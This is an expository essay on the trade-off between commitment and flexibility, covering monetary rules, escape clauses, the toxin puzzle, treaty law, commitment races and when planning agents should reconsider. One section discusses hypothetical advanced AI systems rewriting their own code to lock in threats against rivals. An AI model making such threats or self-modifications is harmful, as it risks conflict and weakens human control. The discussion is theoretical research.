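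If k is zero, the bank has no temptation, so discretion gives the same result as the contingent commitment, and the fixed rule can only do harm. Godwin imagines a similar agent, who wants only the general good and will know more later than now. A rigid promise would prevent such an agent from using what it learns later, with no benefit in return.

But good motives are not enough to make k zero. The government in the flood-plain example builds the dams because it is benevolent. Godwin's buyer faced a similar difficulty when he could find a better use for his £500 after the author had finished the book. An impartial agent avoids time inconsistency when nobody needs to rely on its later choice, or when it would later make the choice it had wanted others to expect. Godwin's objection to binding oneself is strongest in those cases.

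The model also assumes that the bank will keep to its rule. Barro and Gordon considered what happens when only its reputation holds it to the rule. In their version, which leaves out the shock, the loss from inflation is aπ²/2 − b(π − πᵉ), where a measures the harm from inflation and b the benefit from a surprise. If a is 1 and b is 2, the loss is 0 under a rule of zero inflation and 2 under discretion. If the bank cheats while people still expect zero inflation, it can lower the loss to −2.

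Suppose people respond to cheating by expecting the discretionary outcome for one period. By cheating, the bank gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period. If it values next period's losses at 90% of today's, that loss counts as 1.8, so the bank cheats. People realise this and do not believe a promise of zero inflation. The lowest inflation they can believe in is about 0.1, where the gain from cheating equals the discounted loss. A slightly looser commitment can therefore do more good than a perfect one that the agent will not keep.

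### Why contingent commitments are hard to make

A commitment can be contingent, prescribing different acts in different circumstances. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) treats discretion as the kind of rule that guarantees nothing about future behaviour. On this view, an agent can bind itself to respond flexibly. Contingent commitments do so well in the model that choosing a fixed rule may seem odd.

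One difficulty is writing the commitment down. The formula for inflation uses only one number, the shock, but real decisions depend on many facts. A complete plan for a decision that depends on ten true-or-false facts has to cover 1,024 combinations, as well as events that nobody has thought of. Halac and Yared note in a 2014 article on government budgets that fiscal constitutions cannot prescribe a policy for every possible shock, so it may be best to leave governments some discretion.

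Even a complete plan helps little if outsiders cannot tell which circumstances have arisen. Under the formula with λ and k equal to 1, the bank should create inflation of 0.5 after a shock of −1. But a bank would also choose 0.5 if there were no shock and it wanted to cheat people who expected zero. If only the bank can see the shock, it can always cheat by reporting a worse shock than the real one. People will expect that, and the contingent commitment will amount to discretion.

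*Inflationary Finance Under Discretion and Rules* (Barro 1982) distinguishes fully contingent rules from simple ones. An agent that cannot commit to a fully contingent rule has to choose between a simple rule, which captures some of the benefit of steadier expectations, and discretion, which keeps some useful flexibility. Much of the later theory is a search for arrangements that offer a little of both.

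### A minimum level of saving

One solution is to limit the agent's choices in a way that doesn't require anyone to verify her needs. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a saver who expects to learn something about her needs, which only she will know, and expects to be tempted to overspend. They ask which options she should remove in advance.

Suppose she has $1,000 to divide between spending this year, c, and savings for next year, s. Her need for money this year, θ, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. When she plans, she wants to maximise θ log c + log s. When she comes to spend, she maximises θ log c + β log s, where β is 0.75, so she gives next year only three-quarters of the weight she had wanted to give it.

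If anyone could verify her level of need, θ, she could commit to the right spending for each level. Since nobody can, her best option is to require herself to save at least $455 and stay free to save more.

| Her need this year (θ) | Spending she would have planned | Spending without a rule | Spending with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $333 | $400 | $400 |
| 1 | $500 | $571 | $545 |
| 1.5 | $600 | $667 | $545 |

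The minimum affects her only when θ is above 0.9. On those occasions her need averages 1.2, and the $545 limit on her spending is what she would have planned for that need. The limit is therefore right on average but wrong on many occasions. When her need is above 1.2, which happens 30% of the time, she spends less than she would have wanted even when planning calmly. The limit still serves her better than complete freedom would. When her need is 1.5, for example, she spends $55 too little with the limit, but would spend $67 too much without it.

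A tempted saver treats lesser needs as emergencies too. When θ is 1.2, she wants to spend $615, more than the $600 she would have planned for the greatest need she could have, so allowing such high spending would serve only her temptation. Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement in their model therefore always includes a minimum level of saving, which rises as temptation gets stronger. If β falls to 0.6, the saver in this example should save at least $483. At 0.5, she should commit to saving exactly $500 whatever happens.

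These results depend on several assumptions:

- Nobody else can observe or verify the saver's needs.
- Savers cannot insure one another by moving money from those with small needs to those with large ones.
- There is an upper limit to how great the need can be. Without one, complete freedom is sometimes best, because even a very large demand might be genuine.
- Greater needs do not become rarer too abruptly. If they do, a minimum is still part of the solution, but the saver may also do better to forbid some intermediate choices or to impose wasteful penalties on herself.

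The saver could apply the rule by locking $455 in an account until next year. A similar argument supports spending caps for governments that value public spending more than citizens do.

Cheap verification can improve on a simple minimum. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) analyses an agent who is well informed but biased towards higher actions, such as a government that tends to overspend. If audits cost little enough, the best arrangement is a threshold with an escape clause, where the agent chooses freely up to the threshold and can exceed it by requesting an audit that confirms the need. The saver could then take out $600 by showing a hospital bill. When audits are more expensive, the best arrangement may use them only for an intermediate range of actions.

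International trade agreements already work in roughly this way. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes World Trade Organization rules under which governments can set any tariff below an agreed cap. To go above it, they must show that the circumstances justify an exception.

### Paying to break a rule

Another way to allow for emergencies is to let the agent break its commitment if it accepts a penalty. No outsider has to verify the emergency, because an agent that accepts a large penalty probably has a strong reason. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, point out that bank deposits and retirement accounts often charge savers for early withdrawals. Many savers pay these charges, and a major reason is that they suddenly need cash.

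In 1992 the political economist Susanne Lohmann proposed an arrangement of this kind for monetary policy. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker does too little to offset shocks to output. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would do the government some harm. After a small shock, that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can ignore the government's wishes. After a very large shock, the government would gain from dismissing the banker, so the banker gives way to avoid it.

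A simpler version of her idea fits the inflation model. Let λ and k be 1 again. Suppose there is no shock three-quarters of the time, and shocks of +4 and −4 each occur one-eighth of the time. The variance is 4, so the expected losses are still 5 for the fixed rule, 4 for discretion and 3 for the contingent commitment. Now suppose the bank can break its zero-inflation rule after seeing the shock, but doing so adds 1.5 to the loss.

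If people think the bank will break the rule only after a large shock, they expect average inflation of about 0.14. Breaking the rule in an ordinary period would then reduce the loss by only 0.65, which is less than the penalty for breaking it. After a large shock, it would reduce the loss by at least 4. The bank therefore does what people expect. The expected loss is about 3.5, much lower than under either the fixed rule or discretion, even though nobody has to describe the shocks in advance or check that they occurred.

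### When an escape clause weakens the commitment

This result depends on what people expect. Suppose instead that they think the bank will break the rule in every period. They then expect inflation of 1, as under discretion, and agree higher wages. If the bank keeps inflation at zero in an ordinary period, output falls to 1 below normal, which is 2 below its target. Breaking the rule now reduces the loss by 2, more than the penalty of 1.5, so the bank breaks it. People's expectation proves correct, although the bank's aims, the shocks and the escape clause are unchanged.

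The expected loss is now 5.5, made up of 4 from discretion and 1.5 for breaking the rule every time. This is worse than having either a fixed rule with no escape clause or no rule at all.

Maurice Obstfeld raised this objection in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1996), a paper about governments that promise to hold their currencies at a fixed rate. He accepted that a well-designed escape clause can help in principle, but argued that governments may lack the credibility to make one work. In an arrangement like the European Monetary System, governments suffered politically if they changed their exchange rates. That penalty may improve matters, but it can also lead to far worse outcomes than an exchange rate that the government can never change. A sudden switch from confidence to doubt can look like a speculative attack, in which investors rush to sell a currency because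 they expect its value to fall.

In the inflation example, a larger penalty for breaking the rule solves the problem. If the penalty is 3, the bank will not break the rule in an ordinary period, even when people expect it to, because it would gain only 2. It will still break the rule after a large shock, and the expected loss is about 3.9. That is better than the fixed rule but only slightly better than discretion, because the bank incurs the penalty of 3 after every large shock.

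Few agents can set the penalty for breaking a commitment so precisely. A government that abandons an exchange rate loses reputation and votes, and it cannot know beforehand how much of either it will lose. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that breaking a stronger commitment does policymakers more harm, which is a key reason they hold back from making one.

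## Should a commitment be kept once the reasons for it have gone?

Savers and central banks often keep to a rule because a lock or a penalty makes breaking it worse than keeping it. Philosophers have studied a harder case, in which the agent has already received every benefit the commitment could bring and would gain by abandoning it.

### The toxin and the hitchhiker

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) begins with an offer from an eccentric billionaire:

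1. He shows you a vial of toxin that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm.
2. If a reliable brain scanner shows at midnight that you intend to drink the toxin the next afternoon, he will pay you a million dollars in the morning.
3. You don't have to drink it. By the afternoon the money will either be in your account or not, and drinking can't change that.
4. When the afternoon comes, you will therefore have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink.
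5. You can see this at midnight, so you can't sincerely intend to drink, and you don't get the money.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers you a million dollars to intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you ill for a day. You would gladly accept the illness for the money, but you need only the intention to get paid. You can't plan to form the intention now and change your mind later, because someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink. The contract also forbids hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that intentions are like beliefs in that people can't form them just because having them would benefit them.

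In a similar case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a traveller's car breaks down in a desert. He stops the only other driver, a stranger, and offers a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until they arrive. He can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. He knows he won't pay once he is home, because paying would then be worse for him. The stranger can see this in his face and leaves him there. The traveller can't solve the problem by deciding to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do what he knows he won't do.

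The traveller would cheat the driver by refusing to pay, but you harm nobody by not drinking the toxin. The toxin puzzle therefore lets us ask whether you should carry out a plan when you have no duty to anyone else to do so.

### Foresight and resolve

Suppose the lift is worth $1,000 to the traveller and the reward is $100. A sophisticated chooser, like Strotz's consistent planner, works backwards from the last decision. He sees that he won't pay once he is home, so the driver will refuse to take him. He therefore looks for a way to bind himself, perhaps by handing over his watch as security, and would accept any that cost him less than $900 on top of the reward. If he can't find one, he spends the night in the desert.

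The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice instead. A resolute agent picks the best plan available and carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would now prefer something else. A resolute traveller pays the $100 and comes out $900 ahead, without having to leave his watch with anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that McClennen and David Gauthier assess ways of deliberating by how well they serve the agent, and call an act rational if the best way of deliberating leads to it. By that standard, drinking the toxin is rational. Many philosophers find this so implausible that they count it against the theory.

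The experiment in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* found that most subjects were either resolute or naive, with the naive ones ignoring the inconsistency in their own preferences. Very few were sophisticated, meaning that they took the inconsistency into account when planning. This is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't settle which method they ought to use.

### Gauthier's test

Resolve needs a limit, since some plans turn out to be mistakes. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, proposes that when the time comes to act, the agent should compare two things:

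- how well its life will go if it keeps the commitment;
- how well its life would have gone if it had made no such commitment.

The agent should keep the commitment if doing so is at least as good as never having made it, even if breaking it would be better still, as it nearly always would be in these puzzles. Otherwise the commitment has proved foolish, and the agent should do whatever is now best. The traveller should pay, because being home and $100 poorer is better than being stranded. In the toxin puzzle, the agent should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither.

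A commitment can still be binding even if a better one was available. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that is worth that much to him, and later realises that the seller would have taken $50. Gauthier thinks he should still pay the full price. Nobody would deal with a buyer who honoured an offer only if he still thought it was the best he could have made. But if someone promises to come to an unimportant meeting, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for a crucial interview, he doesn't have to go, because he would have done better to promise nothing.

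Gauthier supports his answer to the toxin puzzle by changing the rules. Suppose the billionaire would also pay if you spent the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth that will deliver the toxin in the morning. Most people would put up with the extra misery for a million dollars. Deciding to drink, without being tied down, would bring the same money with less suffering, so Gauthier thinks this must be rational too. A critic can reply that the ropes leave you nothing to decide in the morning. The comparison shows that it would be good to have the intention, which everyone accepts, but not that someone who is free to leave the vial alone has any reason to drink.

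The test gives different results for threats and assurances. Suppose two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it fall into ruin if the other stops helping, though he would rather maintain it alone than lose it. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so under the test he should not carry it out. A rational farmer who foresees this can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier acknowledges that this argument undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

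The test can also prevent useful agreements when the outcome depends on luck. In another of Gauthier's examples, a farmer offers to help his neighbour in return for her help with his harvest. Without a deal, the farmer gets 5 and the neighbour gets 9. If they help each other, she gets 10, and he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, for an average of 6.4. Both would gain from a firm agreement. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him with 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without a deal, so under the test he should break it. The neighbour would then get nothing for her help. She refuses the deal because she can expect only 8 from it (80% of 10), less than the 9 she gets without it.

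Gauthier's remedy is to assess a policy as a whole. Over ten such deals, a farmer who always keeps his word can expect to gain 3 on eight and lose 5 on the other two, which leaves him 14 ahead. Even when he keeps an unlucky promise, he is better off than if he had never had the policy. The same reasoning justifies a company's policy of punishing rivals that cut prices, although each punishment loses money. It doesn't justify what Gauthier calls apocalyptic threats, because an agent who carried out even one would lose more than the whole policy could ever bring in.

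### Rational irrationality

Parfit agrees that becoming someone who keeps commitments can be beneficial, but denies that this makes it rational to keep them. In *Reasons and Persons*, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all anyway, to avoid being identified, so he takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber's best option is to flee. Parfit argues that taking the drug was rational but that the man's actions under its influence are irrational. In the same way, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, even though he will then act irrationally by paying.

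Gauthier and Parfit would therefore give the traveller the same advice in the desert, but they disagree about what he has reason to do at his front door. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) objects that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, that belief would be useful but still false.

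Parfit also argues against a test similar to Gauthier's, which says that it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it has made one's life go better overall. He imagines sharing a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by threatening to set off a bomb. He trains himself to ignore threats, and this once saves his life. Later, in a lapse, the other islander threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. A rescue party has just landed, so he could give up the coconut and soon be free. But he would have died long ago without the disposition, so by this test, it is rational for him to ignore the threat and be blown to pieces.

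An obvious fix is to ask only whether the disposition is useful now. Under this test, Parfit can hand over the coconut, but the traveller is also released from his promise as soon as he gets home, because being trustworthy has already earned him his lift and will now only cost him money. More generally, an agent would have no reason to keep a promise once he had received the benefit he made it for. Counting past benefits avoids this problem, but it can hold an agent to a commitment that has become disastrous.

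### What the puzzles leave open

The rescue party is new information, but nothing unexpected happens to the traveller or to the person with the toxin. At midnight you already know how ill the toxin will make you, and that by the afternoon the money will not depend on drinking it. When the afternoon comes, you want to do something different, but you have learned nothing new. In a footnote, Gauthier sets aside cases where an agent discovers that its situation differs significantly from what it expected. So even a successful argument for drinking the toxin would not show that you should drink it after learning something unexpected.

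Suppose that in the morning your doctor discovers you have a rare allergy, and the toxin would make you ill for a month. Many people would accept a month's illness for a million dollars, so by Gauthier's test they should still drink, even though they had only decided to accept a day's illness. Or suppose the traveller gets home to find that burglars have emptied his house and the $100 is all he has for food that week. Paying would still leave him better off than being stranded, so by the same test he should pay at once, although the driver might readily have agreed to wait if they had discussed the possibility.

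The test goes wrong here because it weighs the change in circumstances against the total benefit of the commitment, so an agent that has gained a great deal must keep the commitment almost whatever happens. It makes more sense to ask which circumstances the commitment was meant to cover. Ulysses, for example, had himself tied to the mast so that he could not go to the Sirens, and that is no reason for him to stay tied in a squall.

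### Unspoken conditions

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks about a man who leaves his weapons with a friend while sane, then goes mad and demands them back. The friend owes him the weapons, but Socrates says the friend should not return them. The arrangement was supposed to serve the owner, and returning the weapons would now endanger him and others. This excuse does not depend on the friend's convenience.

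The Roman philosopher Seneca argues in book IV of *De Beneficiis*, his work on giving and receiving favours, that a promise binds him only if everything is still as it was when he made it. If he has agreed to support someone in court, he can withdraw on finding that the case is against his own father. If he has promised to make a journey, he can stay at home when he hears that robbers are on the road. In his view, every promise has the unstated conditions that he can keep it, that he ought to keep it and that things remain the same.

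Seneca still keeps some unpleasant promises. He will go out to dinner in the cold because he said he would, but not in the snow. Zeno, the founder of Stoicism, promised to lend a man 500 denarii and kept his word after learning that the man was a bad risk. Seneca defends him partly on the ground that the sum was small enough to be worth losing to keep a promise. In Seneca's view, the more harm keeping a promise would do, the more easily a change of circumstances cancels it. Thomas Aquinas cited him on this in the thirteenth century, and lawyers came to call the doctrine *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus"). Godwin's implied reserve belongs to the same tradition.

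Snow differs from cold only by degree, and Seneca judges for himself whether the weather is bad enough to excuse him. So a guest who would rather stay home can always find something that has changed since he accepted the invitation. Suppose the trouble of getting to dinner is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A guest who cancels whenever it is above 50 will miss half his dinners, while one who cancels only when it is above 95 will miss one in 20. If a host spends 9 on a meal that is worth 10 to her when the guest comes and nothing when he doesn't, she needs to be at least 90% sure he will come, so she will cook only for the second guest. An unspoken condition does little harm to a promise if it rarely applies, but it can destroy the promise's value if it covers ordinary inconvenience.

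### Article 62

International law has tried to draw this line precisely. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can leave a treaty because of changed circumstances only if it meets all of these requirements:

- There has been a fundamental change in the circumstances that existed when the states concluded the treaty.
- The parties did not foresee the change.
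- The original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent to the treaty.
- The change radically transforms the extent of the obligations they still have to perform.

Even then, a state cannot use this ground to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary. It also cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty, or of any other international obligation to another party. A state that meets the requirements may suspend the treaty instead of ending it. Under Article 65, the state must notify the other parties, explain its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, give them at least three months to object.

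These requirements rule out most of the first guest's excuses. A treaty still binds if it has only become more expensive or less popular. A government also can't create an excuse by breaking the rules.

Courts have been strict about when changed circumstances release a state from a treaty. In 1973 Iceland argued that changes in fishing had released it from an agreement to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over its fishing limits. The court ruled that a change must make the obligation essentially different from the one the state had accepted, and that this one had not. In 1997 Hungary lost a similar argument over a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary pointed to the end of communism, the project's weaker economic prospects and new knowledge about environmental damage. The court found that these changes, even taken together, did not radically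 transform what Hungary still had to do. It also noted that the treaty already gave the parties ways to take account of new environmental knowledge.

A plea of changed circumstances can still succeed. The European Community suspended its trade concessions to Yugoslavia in 1991, as the country was breaking up in war. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the suspension, reasoning that the agreement had depended on peace in Yugoslavia and on institutions able to carry it out.

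The requirement that the change be unforeseen also helps with Gauthier's unlucky farmer. Because he and his neighbour both knew there was a 20% chance of a bad result, a rule modelled on Article 62 would hold him to his promise, and she could safely help him. If an earthquake destroyed the road between their farms, he might be released even if he had benefited from the arrangement so far. Gauthier's test for a single promise gives the wrong answer in the first case and may do so in the second.

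Article 62's strict test keeps ordinary inconvenience from counting as a change of circumstances, but it risks holding states to some commitments that have lost their point. Hungary remained bound by a treaty for a project that it had come to regard as an environmental danger, and the court could only tell the two countries to negotiate. A series of small changes may also make a commitment pointless even if none of them is radical. States can disagree about what they foresaw, and the convention provides no compulsory court for most such disputes. A party can demand conciliation, but the conciliators' report isn't binding.

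### Commitments made before thinking

An agent that commits too soon can't foresee much, but sometimes it has an incentive to commit early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other must now swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to do this first, and if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

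The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that any agents that choose purely by expected consequences can end up racing to commit. Such agents make threats when they expect to gain by them, and give in to credible threats regardless of how those came about. Each therefore benefits from committing before the other does. What each agent knows matters more than the actual time at which it commits. Once an agent has learned of its rival's commitment, its best response is to yield, so it wants to commit before finding out. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more first, but each has a reason to commit while it is still ignorant.

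Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with advanced AI systems, which might bind themselves by changing their own code. He imagines two that resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying slightly differently, for example because they use different formulas for a fair bargain. Suppose they later have to divide ten units of a resource, of which A can use all ten and B at most five. Under one standard formula, the Nash bargaining solution, the fair division is the one with the largest product of gains, which is five each. Under another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 6.7 for A and 3.3 for B. If A has committed to the second formula and B to the first, they demand 11.7 units between them, so each sees the other as a bully and they fight.

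Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, replied that sensible agents would not give in just because someone else had committed first. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one insists on $6 when $5 would be fair. In the other person's place, Yudkowsky would accept slightly less than five-sixths of the time and otherwise refuse, leaving both with nothing. The person demanding $6 would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so they would gain nothing by committing. In the earlier example of A and B, B could accept A's demand just under three-quarters of the time, which is much better than certain war. But the two would still sometimes fail to agree, even though neither meant to exploit the other. Kokotajlo accepts that rational agents would probably handle such cases well, but is less confident that the AI systems people actually build will. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how to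 resolve the underlying problem in general.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that a superintelligent AI could resist the pressure to commit first by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. Another option is a waiting period during which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. This gives agents time to discover that their demands clash, though they might then race to exploit the waiting period.

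A more ambitious proposal is to be "updateless", which means always following the policy one would have chosen before learning anything. An updateless traveller pays the driver because, before his car broke down, he would have wanted to be someone who pays for lifts. He doesn't need to leave a watch as security, or to foresee each occasion and make a separate promise about it. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a set of commitments all at once.

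The earlier self may choose badly because it knows so little. Suppose an agent has to decide, before it meets anyone, whether to give in to threats. If it gives in, everyone it meets will threaten it, and it will lose 10 each time. If it always refuses, most people won't threaten it, but a few will do so anyway and carry out their threats, and it will lose 100 each time. Refusing is better if fewer than one person in ten would do this. An agent that guesses one in 100 will choose to refuse, expecting to lose an average of 1 per meeting. If the true figure is 30 in 100, it will lose an average of 30 per meeting, three times what it would lose by giving in.

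An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. For example, it could adopt a policy of refusing threats unless it learns that many people carry them out. But the agent must think of that possibility before committing and take it seriously enough, and people who make threats would then have a reason to fake the evidence. No agent can work out all the consequences of a policy beforehand, so it has to decide how long to think before binding itself, and in a commitment race every delay is risky. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

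## How often should an agent reconsider its plans in a changing world?

In an everyday case, someone who decides in the morning to go to the theatre may learn something relevant during the day and have to choose whether to reconsider. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, developed a theory of planning that explains why it is often best to carry on with the plan without reconsidering.

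### Why plans should resist reconsideration

Bratman gives two reasons for planning ahead. Deliberation takes time, and people often have too little time for it when they need to act. They also need to coordinate their actions. Once he has decided to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, he can arrange to see an old friend that afternoon, rule out the afternoon limousine to the airport and agree with his spouse where to meet. If he reconsiders the flight, he has to reconsider those plans too.

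The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report on what seems best given what the agent now believes. If those beliefs turn out to be wrong, the agent has no general reason to act on the report. Bratman thinks this overlooks the effort of preparing a new one. In his example, he has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on the way he hears that a string quartet is also playing. Suppose he would switch if he thought it through, and the quartet would make his evening better by 3 units. If thinking it through and rearranging his plans would make it worse by 5, he does better to go to the theatre as planned. An agent can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that it would reasonably have dropped after reflection.

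A person can't weigh the pros and cons of reconsidering each time, because that would use up the time they are trying to save. People rely instead on habits that determine which news makes them stop and think. Bratman's two-tier view judges these habits by their results. Bratman limits this view by requiring a person to reconsider whenever doing so would obviously be worthwhile, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement.

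Suppose each review of a plan takes c steps, and r is the chance per step that some change makes the plan obsolete. An agent that reviews its plan every k steps spends about c/k steps on reviews for each step of action. Changes arrive on average halfway between reviews, so the agent also wastes about rk/2 steps on outdated plans for each step of action. The total, c/k + rk/2, is smallest when the agent reviews its plan every k = √(2c/r) steps.

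| How often the plan becomes obsolete | Length of a review | Best interval between reviews | Steps lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 400 steps | 2 steps | 40 steps | 10 |
| Once in 100 steps | 2 steps | 20 steps | 20 |
| Once in 100 steps | 8 steps | 40 steps | 40 |

An agent should check its plan twice as often if the world changes four times as fast, and half as often if each check takes four times as long.

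An agent can do much better if it notices at once when its plan has gone wrong. In the second row, an agent that replanned only then would lose 2 steps per 100 instead of 20. But if it failed to notice one change in five, it would still need a scheduled review about every 45 steps and would lose about 11 steps per 100.

### Reopening a resolution and revising it

Bratman's theatregoer has no reason to distrust himself, but a smoker who has resolved to quit does. Holton's *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* defines a resolution as an intention meant to defeat desires the person expects to have later. Holton distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it, which means suspending it while deciding whether to keep it. Under strong temptation, reconsidering tends to lead to revising. Holton compares suspending a resolution to removing the bolts from a sluice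 gate just to feel the force of the water. People can remind themselves of a resolution and their reasons for it without suspending it, and a smoker trying to quit needs to do so.

Holton supports this with Walter Mischel's experiments on children, who could have one cookie as soon as they rang a bell, or two if they waited for an adult. Children were much less successful at waiting when they could see either the one cookie or the two. Successful children covered their eyes, sang or made up games, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that the sight of the cookies led children to reconsider, though it may simply have made them want the cookies more.

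The distinction helps with an old difficulty. People can't give themselves a reason to do something just by deciding to do it, so it is unclear why a resolution should make any difference to a young, healthy smoker who would enjoy this morning's cigarette. Holton answers that it gives her a reason not to reopen the question. If she reopens it anyway, the resolution is only one consideration among many, and she may reasonably decide to smoke. (He thinks that someone who reconsiders in the toxin puzzle should likewise decide not to drink.)

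In *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) states two rules about which intentions people should form. The stricter rule forbids an intention if the person believes she would rationally revise it if she reconsidered. This would prevent a smoker from ever resolving to quit. The weaker rule forbids an intention only if the person believes she should reconsider and revise it, so the smoker can resolve to quit as long as she ought not to reconsider.

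*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the intention not to reconsider just as easily as the intention not to smoke. If so, a second intention adds no protection, and the smoker may need a binding commitment, such as a penalty.

Holton's rule lets people reconsider a resolution when they learn new facts, because it blocks only reconsideration prompted by the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. Someone who becomes convinced that a resolution rested on a false premise can drop it without being weak-willed, unless the conviction is a rationalisation produced by those desires. Persistence can also be a fault. If a man resolves out of curiosity to go two days without water and is desperately thirsty after one, Holton would call it stubborn to continue.

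### Robots on a grid

Bratman suggested that designers of artificial agents could apply his theory more simply than people can. A person who sees that breaking a habit would be better has to justify keeping it, but a designer can install whichever habit works best in the long run. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) outlined an agent whose existing plans limit how much further reasoning it does. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated world for testing such agents. A robot moves around a grid, filling holes with tiles, while objects appear and disappear. Experimenters can vary both how the robot reasons and how fast its world changes.

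In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish each plan before making another, with cautious agents, which replan at every opportunity. They also tested agents that replanned in response to particular events, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, and found that these could outperform bold agents.

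In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a richer Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and scored more for matching the shapes of tiles and holes. She tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where one tick was the time the robot took to move one square. She measured effectiveness by the robot's normalised score.

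The most committed agents generally did better than the least committed ones. The difference was modest, but it was statistically significant except in the worlds that changed slowest and fastest. It was clearest at a rate of change of 20 on her scale, where it was seven times its standard error.

Pollack explains this pattern by two opposing effects. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so it gains little by ignoring them. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by taking time to think, so commitment helps more. In a very fast world, the agent completes only a small share of its tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more. Increasing commitment also stopped helping past a certain point.

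### Agents that decide when to reconsider

Kinny and Georgeff's agents could not change how committed they were as they went along. A decade later, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, added an adaptive agent that could. In their version, an agent scores by visiting holes on a 20-by-20 grid. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the score it could in principle have achieved, and varied two main things:

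- **Dynamism**, the number of steps the world takes for each step by the agent, ran from 1 to 80.
- **Planning cost**, the number of time steps needed to make a plan, was 0, 1, 2 or 4.

They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps each.

Their adaptive agent knows how often new holes appear, but not when or where. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of new holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated, and keeps its current target if that target is nearer than the result. If the average distance is 10 and the agent expects two new holes, the threshold is 5, so it continues towards a hole four steps away but reconsiders one that is six steps away.

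When planning took no time, the bold agent beat the cautious one in slow worlds and lost to it once dynamism passed about 28. Holes lasted between 240 and 960 steps of the world's clock, so at 28 steps per move a hole lasted for roughly 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, and crossing the grid takes 19. In a faster world, a bold agent would therefore often arrive to find its hole gone. The bold agent's advantage in slow worlds is harder to explain, since checking took the cautious agent no time. Schut and Wooldridge appeal to the intuition that an agent should keep a plan longer when the world is unlikely to change.

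When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat the bold and cautious agents at every rate of change. As planning took longer, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it replanned after every step. When planning took longest, the adaptive agent was about as effective as the bold one but made far fewer moves.

In Pollack's experiment, the least committed agents never overtook the most committed ones, even at a rate of change of 60. Her scale is not directly comparable with Schut and Wooldridge's, but reasoning always took her agents time, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent won in fast-changing worlds when planning took no time. Even in a fast-changing world, constant reconsideration is therefore justified only if the agent can finish reconsidering before the world changes again.

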